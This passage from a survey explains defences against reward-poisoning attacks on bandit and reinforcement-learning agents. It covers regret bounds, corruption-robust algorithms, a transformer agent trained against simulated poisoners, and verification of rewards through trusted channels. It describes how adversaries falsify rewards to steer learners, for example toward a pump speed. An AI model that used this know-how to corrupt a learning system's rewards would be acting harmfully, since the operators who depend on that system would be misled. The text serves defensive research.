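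Regret here is the defender's shortfall compared with the single assumed margin that would have worked best over all rounds. The first algorithm, Exp3-DARP, chooses at random among D candidate margins and gives more weight to those that have earned good true scores. Its regret is at most of order

√(T·D·ln D)

even if an adversary also chooses the true rewards. Nika and colleagues prove that no defender can beat the order √(T·log D) in that setting, even one that sees the true rewards and the adversary's probabilities after every round.

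If the true rewards instead come from a fixed distribution and the defender does see all of this, a second algorithm does better. Its regret grows as log T against an adversary who never changes its margin. Against adversaries who learn, its regret grows roughly as the fourth root or the cube root of T, depending on how they learn. Adversaries who change their strategy more smoothly are easier to predict.

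The defender needs both the altered rewards and the model of the attack. A defender who ignores the altered rewards and learns only from past true ones can have regret proportional to T, even when nobody attacks, because past rewards may not help predict the next round's. A defender who uses the altered rewards but doesn't know the attack model fails in the same way if the adversary switches between models.

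In a simulated navigation task with 20 candidate margins, the regret of Exp3-DARP levelled off within 10,000 rounds, while the regret of an undefended agent and of one that always assumed a margin of 0.5 kept growing at a steady rate. An agent that ignored the altered rewards and chose directly among all 512 policies began to improve only very late. The number of options may explain this, since the regret formula, leaving out constants, gives about 770 for 20 margins and about 5,700 for 512 policies.

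Regret in this game is measured against the best version of the same defence, which may perform much worse than the best policy, so a defender with low regret can still control the system poorly. The defender also has to learn its true score after every round, which requires measuring performance through a channel that the adversary cannot reach.

### Guarantees that depend on the total corruption

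Corruption-robust reinforcement learning assumes only that the total corruption, C, is limited, whatever the adversary's aim. The goal is regret that grows no faster with C than necessary. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave the first such guarantee for learning in episodes, measuring corruption by the number of corrupted episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured the size of the alterations instead and removed one of the terms in which C multiplied the regret. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieved the best possible dependence on C without requiring C to be known in advance.

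The table gives the values of these bounds for T = 1,000,000 episodes and C = 500, with a total reward of at most 1 per episode. The values leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

| Work | Growth of regret | Loss per episode |
|---|---|---|
| *Corruption-robust exploration* | (1 + C)·√T + C² | 0.75 |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms* | √T + C² | 0.25 |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 0.0015 |

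Wei and colleagues run several learners side by side, each built for a different guess at C. A learner built for a high C is harder to mislead but wastes more effort when there is little corruption. Their algorithm compares the rewards the learners collect and drops the guesses that do not fit. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) handles an unknown C more simply by fixing a tolerance beforehand, but its guarantee holds only while C stays below that tolerance. The paper also proves that, for its class of problems, every algorithm must lose an amount proportional to C in some cases, even if it knows C.

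That lower limit makes the guarantees weak against a persistent adversary. If someone shifts the reward by 0.1 in every episode, C is a tenth of T, and the learner can lose 0.1 per episode indefinitely without violating the bound. The factors omitted from the table weaken the guarantees further. For example, in one of the algorithms that Wei and colleagues build on, C is multiplied by the number of state-action pairs. With 40 pairs, the bound no longer rules out any possible loss once the average corruption per episode exceeds about 1/40 of the maximum reward per episode.

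C also counts alterations that never reach the learner, because Wei and colleagues define the corruption in an episode as the largest change for any state and action, including those the learner does not try. Suppose an adversary will report 3 instead of 10 whenever the pump runs slowly. Once the learner has settled on the fast speed, the adversary rarely falsifies a reward. But its rule adds to C every minute, so the learner can stay with the fast speed for good and still meet the √T + C guarantee.

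### Training against simulated adversaries

A learner can also acquire its defence through training. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained an agent built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The agent's weights stay fixed once it is in use, and it learns a new task by reading a record of its own recent actions and rewards. Altering those rewards therefore attacks how the agent learns without changing its weights. During training, a separate adversary for each of many simulated tasks learned to alter a fraction of the rewards so that the agent did badly, while the agent learned to identify the best action from the altered record.

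In single-step bandit problems, the trained agent clearly outperformed standard algorithms and algorithms designed to tolerate false rewards. It also outperformed them against adversaries that adapt to its behaviour and in tasks with several states. The method needs clean simulated tasks with known best actions, and it does not guarantee protection against kinds of attack missing from the training. The simulated adversaries tried only to lower the agent's performance, not to steer it toward a particular policy.

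Statistical filters need much less computation. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, which studies a wireless controller with falsified rewards, clips each reward and screens out values too far from the mean. The simulated network kept working well under attack. Such a filter would probably miss the attack on the pump, because the falsified rewards, 6.5 and 7.5, both lie between the two true rewards.

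### Checking a few rewards

An operator who can obtain some rewards through a trusted channel, such as a separately wired meter or a laboratory test of the product, needs fewer assumptions. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked how many checks a bandit learner needs when an adversary can change every unchecked reward to any value from 0 to 1.

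Rangi and colleagues' simplest method checks every reward while the learner is still comparing actions. Once the learner has identified the best action with a failure probability of 1/T, it takes that action for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so falsifying them has no effect. Regret grows as log T, as it would without an attack, and so does the expected number of checks. They prove that fewer checks cannot restore this regret.

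The number of checks can be small. Suppose two pump speeds have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, and the operator knows that the gap is at least 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, 154 checked rewards for each speed are enough for a run of a million steps. The total is 308 checks, or about 0.03% of the rewards. A run of a trillion steps would need only twice as many checks, while halving the gap would quadruple the number.

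Without checks, the attack that reports 0 for every action except the target falsifies equally few rewards. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, their expected number also grows only as log T.

The result weakens if the operator must fix the number of checks in advance. With B checks and K actions, an adversary that can alter rewards without limit can force any learner's regret to be at least proportional to T·√(K/B) on some problem, typically one where the actions' average rewards differ too little for B checks to reveal. Quadrupling the checks only halves this minimum regret. If the adversary's alterations total at most C, and it must commit to them before seeing the learner's choice, another algorithm in the paper keeps regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√B.

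Rangi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with several states to later work. In that setting, checking a reward would establish what an action yields immediately but not the value of the states that follow, so the learner would also need trustworthy readings of the state. The best action can also change as a plant ages. A learner that no longer uses its rewards cannot detect this, so the operator would have to repeat the checks from time to time.
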